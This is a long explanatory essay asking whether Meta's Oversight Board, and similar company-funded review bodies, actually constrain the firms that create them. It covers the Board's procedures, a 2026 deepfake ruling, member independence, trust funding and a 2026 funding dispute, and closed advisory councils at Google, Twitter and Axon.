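# Do Quasi-Judicial Review Bodies Constrain Tech Companies? Meta's Oversight Board and the Review of Frontier AI

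## What these review bodies are and what constraint means

A quasi-judicial body decides disputes as a court does, by applying rules to particular cases and giving reasons, but it is not a court. Governments have long used such bodies for disputes over things like tax and planning. The best-known private one in the technology industry is the Oversight Board, which Meta created to rule on content decisions on Facebook, Instagram and, later, Threads. It took its first cases in 2020. Its members come from outside the company, and Meta has promised to carry out their rulings on particular posts.

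Meta otherwise has wide discretion (freedom to decide as it likes within the law) over what its users may post. Developers of the most capable AI models also have considerable discretion over when a model is ready for staff, customers or the public. Some people see the Oversight Board as a template for reviewing those decisions too. Whether it is a good template depends on whether a review body that a company sets up can limit what that company does.

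### Why Facebook wanted a court

In early 2018 Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) faced criticism for several reasons. American investigators were documenting how Russian operatives had used the platform during the 2016 presidential election. In March newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of users without their consent. The same month, United Nations investigators blamed social media for helping to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. These were different failures, and an appeals court for posts would have done nothing about Cambridge Analytica. But together they made people ask why one company, in which one man controlled most of the shareholder votes, should set the terms of public debate in so many countries.

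Noah Feldman, a constitutional scholar at Harvard Law School, had already proposed in a memo to Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, that the company set up something like its own supreme court. When a company decides what speech to allow, it weighs free expression against safety or dignity, and many users will think it wrong whichever way it decides. Constitutional courts have the same difficulty, but the losing side puts up with their judgments partly because the judges are independent and publish their reasons. Feldman thought a company could earn some of the same acceptance by handing its hardest cases to a similar body.

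Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, publicly suggested "some sort of structure, almost like a Supreme Court" that April, according to the legal publication Lawfare. In November 2018 he announced a plan for an independent body. He wrote that Facebook should not make so many important decisions about speech and safety on its own. The body, he argued, would keep too much decision-making from concentrating inside the company, hold it to account, and assure users that commercial motives were not driving the decisions. The last reason differs from the others because a body could reassure users without shifting any power away from the company.

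Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs, released a draft charter for the Oversight Board in January 2019. His *Charting a Course for an Oversight Board for Content Decisions* (Clegg, 2019) presented the Board as a way for people to appeal to an independent body. In October 2019, the company set up a trust to hold the Board's money, which comes from Meta. The first 20 members took their seats in May 2020 and began accepting cases that October, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook establishes oversight board to review content moderation decisions*.

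### How a case moves through the Board

Two documents set the Oversight Board's procedure. The Charter (Oversight Board, 2023, February version) gives the Board its powers, and the longer Bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025, June version) contain nearly all the deadlines.

A user whose post Meta removed, or who reported a post that Meta left up, must first appeal to Meta. If Meta stands by its decision and the content is eligible, the user gets a reference number and has 15 days to appeal to the Board. Meta can also refer to the Board cases that it considers significant and difficult.

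A committee of Board members then picks cases by majority vote. It has 90 days from the appeal or referral, and can take longer in exceptional circumstances. According to the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed*, the members look for cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies.

Each standard case goes to a panel of five. The Board's staff assign members at random from those available, and at least one must come from the region that the post mainly affects. The panel reads a statement from the user, Meta's record of how it handled the post, and Meta's reasons. It may also consult outside experts and ask Meta for more information. Meta can refuse such a request if it determines that the panel does not reasonably need the material, or on grounds such as technical difficulty, legal privilege, privacy or safety. Facebook's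 *Draft Charter* (2019) proposed broader access. Facebook, helped by the Board's staff, was to make sure that reviewers had all the relevant material the company had when it made its decision.

The panelists deliberate in private, and none may abstain. They aim for consensus and otherwise decide by majority. Their draft then goes to the whole Board, where a majority can send the case to a new panel. Meta can check some decisions for personal data before release, but it has no authority over their substance. The Board aims to publish its decision within 90 days of announcing that it has taken the case.

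After the Board publishes a case decision, Meta has seven days to carry out the ruling on the particular post, unless doing so could break the law. Meta must also look for identical content in a parallel context and act on it, but only where Meta itself determines that it has the technical and operational capacity. The Board may also make recommendations about Meta's rules or systems. Meta must respond to these publicly within 60 days of publication but need not follow them. According to Meta's own half-yearly account, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the company had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025.

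The timetable has loosened. An older Oversight Board chart, from when the company was still called Facebook, showed the whole process ending within 90 days of Facebook's final decision. Under the present Bylaws, it can take 15 + 90 + 90 + 7 = 202 days if the user files on the last day and every stage takes the full time. That total assumes the Board announces the case on the day it selects it, and the 90 days for deciding are only a target.

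Some matters follow other procedures. Urgent cases can get an expedited review, which takes at most 30 days. Meta can also ask for a policy advisory opinion, a long non-binding opinion on a general question. When Meta admits a mistake as soon as the Board raises a case, the Board can issue a short summary decision. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* includes a recent example. Meta had removed an educational Instagram post about the anatomy of the vulva, then restored it behind a warning screen after the Board told it about the user's appeal.

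### A faked councillor

One case from 2026 went through all the standard steps. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted an album that included a short, apparently AI-generated video of a Labour Party councillor in Scotland. In it she seems to say that refugees are welcome even if they rape women, because white people do that too. She never said this. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), the councillor and one other person reported the video, but Meta's systems did not send it to a human reviewer. Both appealed, and again no human at Meta looked at it. The other person then took the case to the Board.

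Meta's specialists examined the video only when the Board took up the case, and they decided to leave it up. The Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026), which announced the case on 21 May 2026, gives their reasons. Meta's ban on unwanted manipulated images protects private adults but not adult public figures. Meta read the remark about rape as concerning some refugees, so it did not count as an attack on refugees as a group. Meta also decided that the video did not need an AI label because it was satirical, had drawn little engagement and had not appeared during an election or crisis. Meta promised in advance, in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), its page about the case, to carry out whatever the Board decided.

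The public then had two weeks to comment. The Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) contains a submission from the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law, a Ukrainian organisation, which argued that a local councillor has no press office or legal team and should not get as little protection as a cabinet minister. Niamh McIntyre, a reporter at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London, argued that many fakes of British politicians come from creators in South Asia whom Meta pays for popular posts. One creator in Pakistan told her that he made $1,500 a month from a single page. She thought the most useful thing Meta could do was change whom it pays, since new pages would replace any it took down.

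The Board ruled on 17 September 2026, 119 days after announcing the case and 29 days past its own target. It overturned Meta's decision and ordered the company to remove the video. A majority held that the video accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crime, which Meta's rule on hateful conduct forbids. A minority thought the video was really aimed at the councillor's supposed opinions, and that political speech should have more freedom. The members also disagreed about what Meta should have done if the video had not been hateful. Most favoured a "High Risk AI" label, some preferred a milder one, and others would have removed the video as misinformation. The Board did not accept that the rule on bullying protected the councillor, because she is a public figure.

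That same day the Board overturned Meta in a companion case about a faked video of a young Muslim campaigner. On its case page, *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), Meta committed to comply within seven days, act on identical content where it could, and respond to the Board's advice after a review. Constantin (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the Board made nine recommendations across the two cases. Those in the councillor's case included wider use of labels and heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI content. Meta's response was due on 16 November.

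Such answers can be hard to grade. Meta replied to an earlier set of recommendations on AI content by saying that its existing crisis procedures already covered one of them and that it had partially implemented three. Although Meta had met its duty to reply, the Oversight Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* treated the crisis procedures as at most a partial step, too slow for a changing conflict.

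### What sets a quasi-judicial body apart

Both Meta's internal appeals desk and the Oversight Board reviewed the councillor's case. The appeals desk settles far more disputes than the Board, but it belongs to the company and seldom gives the user more than an outcome. Board members are outsiders who publish their reasoning and treat their earlier rulings as highly persuasive in similar cases.

An advisory council is a more distant comparison. Its members discuss general questions when the company invites them to, but they don't hear disputes or make decisions. The Board does similar work when Meta asks for a policy advisory opinion. The name "Oversight Board" also makes it easy to confuse the Board with a committee of the company's board of directors. Directors have legal authority over management, which Board members lack, but they owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and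 users cannot file cases with them.

A regulator draws its powers from statute and can usually demand documents and impose fines without the company's consent. The Board has only the powers listed in its Charter, which nobody can amend without Meta's agreement. Its members decide whether Meta acted consistently with its own content policies and values, paying particular attention to human rights norms on free expression. This makes the Board less like a supreme court than an arbitrator applying a contract that one party wrote. The private dispute bodies certified under the EU's Digital Services Act are quasi-judicial in the same sense, although their decisions do not bind the platforms.

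### Three tests for constraint

None of this settles whether the Board constrains Meta. A body constrains a company if it passes three tests: it makes the company act differently than it otherwise would have, the change concerns something the company cares about, and the company cannot easily undo it.

Under the counterfactual test, a review body constrains a company if the company would have acted otherwise without it. Perfect compliance is not enough to show this, because a company complies most easily with orders to do what it was going to do anyway. The best evidence is a position that the company took before the ruling and then had to abandon. The councillor's video is a clear example, since Meta's specialists had reviewed it and chosen to keep it. The anatomy post is less clear because, although the Board's inquiry led Meta to restore it, Meta did not want to defend the removal once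 someone checked it. Cases that Meta refers are the hardest to interpret, because under the Bylaws they should have strong arguments on both sides, and an undecided company may be happy with either result.

The stakes test is whether a matter is important to the company. Revenue, growth, product design, launch timing and relations with powerful governments all qualify. A single post almost never does, however much it matters to the person in it. One rough sign of high stakes is that the company spends money or political capital to get its way.

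The reversal test is whether the company could ignore or reverse the result without serious consequences, such as a lawsuit, a fine, the resignation of respected reviewers or a week of bad press. A company can also evade a ruling by following it exactly and then rewriting the rule it was based on.

All three are matters of degree, but a body has to do reasonably well on all of them *in the same decision*. Suppose that an online marketplace suspends 200,000 sellers a year and sets up an independent panel to hear their complaints. The panel takes 40 cases and finds for the seller in 30. The marketplace reinstates all 30 within a week and reports full compliance. In 22 of those cases, though, its staff had spotted the error as soon as they pulled the file and would have corrected it anyway. The marketplace resisted reinstating the other eight sellers, but they are tiny and bring in little in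 fees. Within two months it suspends five of the eight again under a new clause in its terms. Meanwhile it goes on suspending sellers who undercut its own-brand goods, a practice that earns it millions and that the panel has no power to examine. The marketplace has obeyed every ruling, but the panel has changed its business only by keeping three small sellers on the site.

Correcting individual mistakes is different from limiting a company's power, though evidence of the first is often offered as proof of the second. The three sellers and the councillor did benefit, and a body that only corrects mistakes may well be worth having. Ordinary courts are useful even though they spend most of their time on disputes that are trivial to the defendant. But courts also hear large cases, and the possibility of a large case affects how companies behave in small ones.

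The tests can also miss some effects of review. A company that expects review may drop a bad policy before anyone complains, which would be a constraint that leaves no ruling. Meta also had to publish its reasons for keeping the councillor's video up, which it would hardly have done otherwise for a post with so few reactions. Such publicity can make the decision harder to repeat, though it is not itself a constraint.

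On the councillor's video, the Board does well on the counterfactual test and fairly well on reversal, because Meta would have to openly break a promise to restore it. The Board does badly on stakes, because the album had drawn a little over 5,000 views in ten months and Meta lost almost nothing by removing the video. The Board's recommendations have higher stakes, but Meta only has to reply to them. A company might fight heavier penalties for repeat offenders, which would affect accounts that bring in traffic. It might also fight McIntyre's proposal, which came from a commenter and not from the Board, and which would affect what Meta pays its creators.

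## Whether the reviewers judge independently

When the panel ordered Meta to take down the councillor's video, it overruled the company that funds its members' pay. Reviewers are independent if they can do that without losing anything themselves. Their independence depends on who picks them, how long they can stay, who can dismiss them, how they earn their fees, and whether they can find out what the company knows. The Oversight Board's rules protect members well against punishment for a particular ruling. The rules do much less to counter members' shared interest in keeping Meta willing to pay, or to give them access to facts that Meta withholds.

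### Who picks the members

Under the Oversight Board's Charter, Meta chose the first co-chairs, Meta and the co-chairs together chose the other initial members, and the trustees who hold the Board's money made the formal appointments. Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) gives the planned size as 40 members.

Meta helped select the Oversight Board's members for some years. When three more people joined in May 2022, Harris (2022), Meta's vice-president for governance, wrote in *Introducing New Members of the Oversight Board* that the company and the Board had selected them together. In 2023, the Board announced that Meta would withdraw from selection once two searches then under way had finished. The Board also cut its target size to 26, and it now has 21 members. A committee of members screens candidates, and the whole Board votes on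 each one. Meta can still suggest candidates, as can anyone else.

The three people who joined the Board in May 2022, Paolo Carozza, Khaled Mansour and Pamela San Martín, are now its co-chairs. Carozza and San Martín announced Mansour's promotion in *Oversight Board Leadership Update* in April 2026, as two of the original co-chairs reached their six-year limit. So Meta had a say in recruiting everyone who now leads the Board. This is less evidence of bias than it may seem, since presidents appoint judges who later rule against them, mostly because a president can do nothing to a judge afterwards.

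Meta also selects the trustees, who include three to six individuals and a trust company. They can reject a candidate whom the Board has elected. The signatories of a company agreement (Oversight Board, 2023) include Catherine O'Regan, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court, and Robert Post, a former dean of Yale Law School. People like them have their own reputations to protect, but this is a safeguard only as long as Meta keeps choosing such people.

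### Terms, dismissal and pay

Oversight Board members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total, and renewal is close to automatic. Under the Board's Bylaws, a committee of members lists those who want to stay, and the trustees approve anyone who has fulfilled their contract. In April 2023, 17 of the original 20 members began a second term. Meta took no part in the review, and the Board had ruled against the company more often than for it during the first term. Judges on renewable terms are most exposed to pressure when a term is about to end, but Board members face little risk of losing their seats at that point.

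During the 2019 consultation, people objected to Facebook having the power to dismiss Board members. According to Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019), the company responded by giving that power to the trust. The trustees can dismiss a member only for breaking the code of conduct, never for a decision about content. They can act after a two-thirds vote of the Board or on their own initiative. The code is broad, though, and one disqualifying condition covers any matter that "creates a reputational risk to the board or its mission". A member who campaigned loudly against Meta could conceivably fall under it, and the trustees would decide whether that was the case.

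Each member's contract sets a fixed fee, paid every quarter once the staff certify that the member has done the work. The Charter forbids tying pay to case outcomes. Members contract with a limited liability company, not with Meta, and under the trust agreement (Oversight Board 2023), the trust is that company's sole owner. As a result, nobody at Meta can stop an individual member's fee or end their term early.

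### Co-chairs as managers

Until 2025, the trustees approved the budget as managers of the Board's company, while a separate group, the members, ruled on posts. The Bylaws of June 2025 made every co-chair a manager as well. Stephen Neal, who chairs the trustees, wrote in the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) that the change would create a single space for strategy, budget and operations.

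The change gives the reviewers more control over their own institution. Co-chairs now help to approve the budget and to hire or dismiss the executive director, whose staff prepare the cases. A body that can direct its own staff is harder for outsiders to weaken. But the people who decide how sharply to criticise Meta now also have to worry about the Board's finances. Although the trustees still make the requests for money, a co-chair, Carozza, was "pleased to share" in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had extended its funding through 2028.

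Co-chairs, who speak for the Board in public, also have less protection in their posts than ordinary members have in their seats. The managers can remove a co-chair from the post without a vote of the Board, though the person would remain a member. The Bylaws list no grounds that the managers must show.

### What only Meta knows

A panel can ask Meta for information beyond the basic case file, such as how many people saw a post or whether similar posts exist, but Meta may refuse.

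Meta often answers the Oversight Board's questions. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the panel recorded that the company had responded to all of its questions. Such answers can reveal things that the public would otherwise never see. Wong and Floridi (2022), in *Meta's Oversight Board*, cite the legal scholar Evelyn Douek on the Board's ability to expose internal rule books and lists. In an early case about a post that quoted Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, the Board found that Meta's rule against praising or supporting dangerous organisations did not define "praise" or "support" or tell users which organisations it covered.

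Data on how often Meta gets things wrong have been harder to obtain. In one case, Meta had removed posts from people on opposing sides of the abortion debate, although the posts did not break its rule on violence and incitement. The Board could overturn the removals, but it also wanted to know whether they were isolated mistakes or part of a pattern. It recommended that Meta regularly publish the data the company uses internally to measure how accurately it enforces that rule. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's five-year review from December 2025, reports that Meta had not provided the data and acknowledges that the Board never gets as much access as it would like.

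This limits independence even if nobody pressures a member. The panel can judge the posts in front of it freely, but the company decides whether it learns about the thousands of others. The Board has tried to build its own evidence. Its data team used the Meta Content Library, a research tool that Meta provides, to measure what happened after Meta relaxed its treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed" (roughly, "martyr"). The team found that the number of posts a day containing the word rose 19.5% among posts with over 50,000 views. That shows an effect on what people could read, but not how many removals had been mistakes, which is the sort of figure the Board wanted in the abortion case.

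### How often the Board overturns Meta

Defenders of the Board often cite how frequently it rules against Meta. Wong and Floridi found that by September 2022 it had overturned Meta in 20 of 27 decisions, or 74%. They saw this as a sign of assertiveness but warned that such statistics do not ensure independence.

Overturn rates are difficult to compare across years because the Board's mix of cases has changed. In 2024 it issued 65 decisions: 32 standard, two expedited and 31 summary. Meta has already conceded the summary cases, so they count as overturned whatever the members think. Even if the Board had sided with Meta in every other case that year, the overturn rate would have been 31 ÷ 65, or 48%. The count can also overstate how often the Board upholds Meta. The account-ban ruling of June 2026 appears on the Board's website as five decisions upholding Meta, one for each post, although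 all five came from one dispute over one user.

The greater problem is that the Board picks its cases. It received 558,235 appeals in 2024. If Meta was wrong in only one in 20 of them, it would have made about 27,900 mistakes, enough to fill the Board's docket for more than 400 years at the 2024 pace. A committee choosing from so many appeals could produce almost any overturn rate it wanted. The US Supreme Court, which also chooses most of its cases, reverses the lower court more often than not, but lawyers do not conclude that lower courts are usually wrong.

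Even a timid Board could have a high overturn rate, because it could choose obvious mistakes that Meta was happy to correct. The ruling on the councillor's video is better evidence of independence, and so is an early ruling that made it harder for Meta to escape review. Meta had removed an Instagram post about breast cancer because it showed a nipple, then restored it after the Board took the case. The Board held that Meta could not end a review by reversing its own decision. Otherwise Meta could have avoided a ruling in any embarrassing case by conceding it.

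### Criticism and silence

The Board can also show independence by speaking out when no ruling requires it to. In 2025, journalists revealed that Meta's rules had let its chatbots engage in "sensual" role-play with children, and that the company had internally projected it would earn $16 billion in 2024 from scams and advertisements for banned goods. Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, which reviewed the year's revelations that December, found that the Board had not responded to them. Meta disputes much of the reporting.

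Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University who wrote a history of the Board's creation without taking money from Facebook, told Platformer that the funding might make members less willing to push back. For many of them, she argued, "it's just a very nice paycheck" that they would rather not give up.

The rules on pay and dismissal do not really answer Klonick's worry. They protect a member who votes against Meta in a case, but her worry makes most sense when applied to the Board as a whole. If Meta decided that the Board was no longer worth the cost, every member would lose their fee at once. Members who feared this might freely overturn Meta's decisions on single posts, which have little effect on the company, but stay quiet about its income. That fits the 2025 record fairly well.

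Carozza gave Platformer a different explanation. He said he had never liked the comparison with a court, because it had pushed the Board to act like one. Courts do not comment on disputes that nobody has brought to them, and the Board had copied their restraint. "I think that has constrained us," he said. He agreed that the Board had much more room to speak generally and said it was planning consultations on child safety.

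This explanation fits much of the same record, since a court would also rule on posts and ignore a scandal about advertising. It fits the events of January 2025 less well. Meta's announcement of looser rules on hate speech and an end to its existing approach to fact-checking surprised the Board. The Board had no case to decide, but it issued a statement anyway, welcoming the revised approach to fact-checking. It set aside its judicial reserve to praise Meta but not to criticize it, which seems to fit Klonick's explanation better than Carozza's.

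Some members have criticized Meta more bluntly when speaking for themselves. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member recalls publicly denouncing Meta's retreat from content moderation. That member was still on the Board in 2026, and maintains that being funded solely by Meta has not compromised the Board's independence. Because the member is paid under this arrangement, that assurance is weaker evidence of independence than the public criticism.

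The Board as a body became more critical in 2026. In June it ruled on the account ban, which Meta had referred as a pilot for reviewing accounts as well as posts. Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had twice shown a bullseye over a female journalist's face. The Board agreed with the ban but criticised Meta's handling of the case. Meta had not reviewed the threats promptly, and it acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. It had restricted the account ten times, but only by blocking live broadcasts. More than 750 people sent comments, many saying they had lost accounts without an explanation or a working appeal. The Board treated this as a failure of due process, the fair procedure people are owed before a penalty.

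The Board's criticism applied to many users beyond the one in the case, which most rulings on single posts can't do. But Meta had chosen the case, and the Board ruled in its favor. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* quotes the company's reply, which welcomed the decision and noted that the Board had upheld the ban.

The statement that the Oversight Board (2026) released on 20 October departed more clearly from how a court works, because it answered no appeal and decided no case. Two weeks before the US midterm elections, the co-chairs criticised Meta for removing an Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against President Trump, and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during his election campaign. They called these recurring failures and complained that Meta still published no measures of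 how well its election work performed, which the Board had asked for after Brazil's 2022 election. They also wrote that it remained unclear why "No Kings" had not been in cross-check, the programme that gives prominent accounts an extra review.

Speaking up for opponents of a president whose goodwill Meta wants took some courage, and on Carozza's account it is what one would expect once the Board stopped imitating a court. But what the Board said was more cautious than its timing. Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, reported that Meta blamed technical glitches while critics complained of suppression. The co-chairs called the removal of the "No Kings" account an "enforcement error", which is close to Meta's explanation. On Lula's accounts, they complained that Meta had enforced its fraud rules too strictly against an advertiser,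 though the Board had stayed silent the year before when the scandal was that Meta enforced those rules too leniently and made money from it.

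## Who funds the body and who can close it

When the co-chairs criticised Meta in October 2026, in the statement Combs reported, the Board had secure funding only until the end of 2028. Meta could not cut their fees over what they wrote, but it could decide not to keep the Board going into 2029.

A review body is permanent if the company can neither close it nor cut off its funding. Permanence is different from independence. A panel may judge this year's cases freely even though the company has already decided not to fund a panel next year. A company could also guarantee its ethics office money forever but staff it with executives who report to the chief executive. In the United States, Congress cannot cut a sitting federal judge's pay or abolish the Supreme Court. Oversight Board members have something like the pay protection while their contracts last, but nothing like the protection against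 abolition.

### How the trust works

In an ordinary trust, a person or company (the settlor) hands property to trustees, who manage it for named beneficiaries. The beneficiaries can sue if the trustees misuse it. *Independence With a Purpose* (Thomas, Duda and Maurer, 2019) explains that this arrangement did not suit Facebook because the company could not treat all of its users as beneficiaries. A charitable trust did not suit it either, because reviewing posts would not normally count as a charitable purpose. Delaware law allows a third kind of trust, which has a stated purpose but no beneficiaries or charitable aim. Many other states limit such trusts to 21 years, but Delaware sets no time limit.

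The Board's trust exists to fund and protect independent review of decisions about online content. Meta pays into the trust and gives up its claim to the money. A trust company holds the money, and the individual trustees direct it to the Board's own company, which pays members, staff and rent.

The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back. Under the current trust agreement (December 2025 version), which the Oversight Board publishes, Meta may swap the trust's assets only for tax reasons and only if the trustees agree that the new assets are worth as much. If the trustees conclude that the trust can no longer serve its purpose, whatever remains goes to organisations that protect free expression, which Meta would help to choose.

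The agreement does not protect the next payment in this way. Nobody has to add money to the trust, except that Meta must cover the managers' insurance premiums if the trust cannot. The trustees may send Meta a financial report and recommend further funding, but Meta can accept or refuse the recommendation "in its sole and absolute discretion". The Charter and the Bylaws cannot override these terms, because the Oversight Board's rules give the trust agreement priority whenever the documents conflict.

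Suppose the trust holds $45 million and the Board spends $30 million a year. If Meta stopped paying today, it could not get the $45 million back, and the Board could operate for 18 months before running out of money. Meta would know in advance when the money would run out, because the trust company must send it financial statements every month. The public can see those statements only if Meta approves them and the trust company then chooses to publish them.

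Meta also has power over the trustees, who would have to argue with it for more money. It appoints them and can tell any of them to resign, without giving a reason, in the last six months of a term. It can do the same early in a renewed term, and an amendment of December 2025 appears to have lengthened that early window from six months to twelve. Renewed terms last three years, so Meta would be able to dismiss a reappointed trustee during 18 of the 36 months. Trustees have no say over rulings on posts, so this power does not threaten a panel's independence, but the risk of losing a job that pays at least $200,000 a year makes them weaker negotiators for the Board.

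The trustees cannot set up another company or move the funds to a similar trust without Meta's consent.

### What Meta has paid

Facebook put $130 million into the trust in 2019. Harris (2019), in *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board*, wrote that this should last at least the first two terms of members, or about six years. That works out to about $22 million a year. He added that Facebook intended to keep funding the Board, and that annual reports would help it assess the need.

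In 2022, well before the first sum was due to run out, Meta committed another $150 million. The Oversight Board had by then published 25 case decisions, and the chair of the trustees called the money "a vote of confidence" in its work. In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for the next three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). That was over a third more per year than Facebook had planned in 2019.

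It is unclear how much of the 2024 promise was new money. Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reports that the Board had received more than $280 million by April 2026. The 2019 and 2022 payments alone add up to $280 million, so if Meta had been adding $30 million a year, the total should have been well above that. Either Engadget's estimate was low or some of the yearly money came out of what Meta had already paid in.

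### The 2026 funding dispute

On 2 April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had told Board members it might stop funding the Board after 2028. The sources said Meta had already cut funding significantly for 2026 and signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. Staff expected another round of layoffs, and Meta was sending the Board fewer cases and policy questions. The two sides were negotiating a compromise, and one option was for the trust to create a new body that would work for other platforms. Tech Brew's summary the next day, *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026), said that ending all funding was not Meta's preferred option.

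Meta told Engadget that it had committed to fund the Board through 2028 and that "nothing has changed". A Board spokesperson said that it was in "meaningful discussions" with Meta about its future and that nobody had made any decisions. An unnamed source told Engadget that the payment for 2028 was smaller than earlier ones and that Meta had paid only half of it. The source linked the delay in paying the rest to talks over the Board's future, including whether it could work for other companies, which Meta had so far not agreed to.

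These accounts are compatible, because Meta could keep a promise to fund the board through 2028 while paying it less each year and planning to stop afterwards. In its statement, Meta did not mention the size of the payments or anything after 2028, which were the main points of the sources' account.

Then, on 28 May, Carozza announced that Meta had committed more money to keep the Board operating through 2028. This lends the unnamed sources some support, because the Board would not have needed more money if Meta had already provided enough for those years and nothing had changed.

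The Board did not disclose the size of the top-up, Reuters reported. At the $30 million a year promised in 2024, running the Board for the 31 months from June 2026 through December 2028 would cost $77.5 million. A much smaller top-up could still be enough if the trust already held most of that money or if the Board had shrunk considerably.

The top-up may also include the half of the 2028 payment that Meta had reportedly not yet paid. Carozza called the money additional but did not say whether it came on top of the full 2028 payment. The commitment still ends in 2028, the year the sources said support might stop. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) reported both the top-up and the unresolved talks about the Board's future.

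### Three bodies that ended

Google, Twitter and Axon each closed or lost an outside body more abruptly. All three bodies were advisory councils with fewer powers than the Board. These cases show how easily a company can end outside scrutiny, but they are weak evidence of how a company would treat a quasi-judicial body, which issues rulings.

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an eight-member council on AI ethics, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. The members were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as face recognition, but Google had no duty to follow their advice. They included Luciano Floridi, who later co-wrote the study of the Oversight Board's overturn rate. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against another member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration.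 A different member withdrew. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement and before the first meeting, Google gave way to its employees and closed the council, saying it would find other ways to get outside opinions. Because the council never advised on an AI product, it did not lead Google to change any.

Twitter's Trust and Safety Council lasted much longer. From 2016, outside organisations, eventually about 100, volunteered advice on problems such as harassment and child safety, but they had no power over posts or policies. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. On 8 December three members resigned publicly and warned that users were becoming less safe. Four days later the company dissolved the council by email, less than an hour before its members were due to meet staff online. It did not change its policies in response. The day after the purchase, Musk had also promised that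 a new content moderation council would meet before he reinstated any banned accounts, but he restored Donald Trump's account three weeks later without such a council.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 with members from universities, civil liberties groups and policing. The board could advise the company but not stop it. In 2019 it recommended that Axon keep face recognition out of its body cameras, and Axon agreed. In the spring of 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers.

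On 2 June 2022, nine days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop such attacks. This went far beyond the trial that most of Axon's ethics board had just opposed, and nine of the board's 12 members resigned. On 5 June, as the resignations were becoming public, Axon paused the project. Smith already knew about the resignations, because he expressed regret in his statement on the pause that some members had withdrawn.

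This was a better result than the members had achieved by staying. After they voted against the project, Smith announced a more ambitious version of it. Within days of their departure, Axon paused the project. Of the three tests, the pause did well on stakes, because Smith had put his own name to the project and tied it to a national tragedy. It did fairly well on the counterfactual test, because Axon had publicly committed itself before retreating, but many people outside the company also attacked the plan and may deserve some of the credit.

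The result looks weaker because Axon could reverse it. The company paused the drones but did not promise to abandon them. The members who had left could no longer see its plans before the public did, and could only object as outsiders. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, which the ethics board had advised against six years earlier.

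Resigning can work only once, and its effect depends on whether the company's customers or owner care. Axon sells mainly to police forces and city governments, whose officials have to defend their purchases in public, and the loss of nine respected advisers was likely to make that harder. But Musk had bought Twitter partly to break with its approach to moderating speech, so the resignation of people associated with that approach probably did not trouble him much.

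### Can a body constrain the company that renews it?

Evelyn Douek argues in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* that the Board's decisions have force only as long as Meta agrees that they do. One could go further and conclude that a body that needs its sponsor to renew it cannot constrain that sponsor at all. On this view, Meta would stop funding the Board if a ruling ever harmed the company more than the Board benefited it. The members know this, so they avoid such rulings without Meta having to threaten them.

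The usual reply is that closing the Board would also have drawbacks for Meta. Journalists would write about it, regulators might take more interest in the company, and Meta would have to explain why it no longer needed a body it had praised for years. Turner, writing for Meta two weeks before the funding story broke, called the Board "an industry-leading model of independent oversight".

The reply is correct, but it gives the Board only limited freedom to rule against Meta. Suppose, for illustration, that closing the Board would cost Meta $150 million in lost goodwill, and that running it for another three years would cost $90 million. Meta would then accept rulings that cost it up to 150 − 90 = $60 million over those years. If they cost more, it would do better to close the Board. So a body that depends on renewal can constrain its sponsor only as long as funding it and following its rulings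 cost the sponsor less than the reputational damage from closing it.

Money already in the trust raises the cost of rulings that Meta will tolerate before closing the Board. If Meta had paid the $90 million in advance, closing the Board would save it nothing, and it would tolerate rulings costing up to $150 million. The trust is valuable to the Board's members because of this protection, which is strongest just after a large payment and weakens as the money runs down. One would therefore expect bold criticism early in a funding period and more caution while the next one is being negotiated.

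The record does not fit that pattern neatly. The October 2026 statement came five months after the top-up, as the argument predicts. But the Board also criticised Meta in March 2026, when the cuts were under way and the Board's own future was under discussion. Tech Brew reported its warning that Community Notes, the user-written corrections that replaced professional fact-checking in the United States, were not a proper substitute and could create serious human rights risks if Meta expanded them worldwide. And in April 2025, according to Tolomia, the Board sharply criticised the looser rules on immigration and gender identity that Meta had announced that January. Members who cared only about renewal would probably have criticised Meta less.

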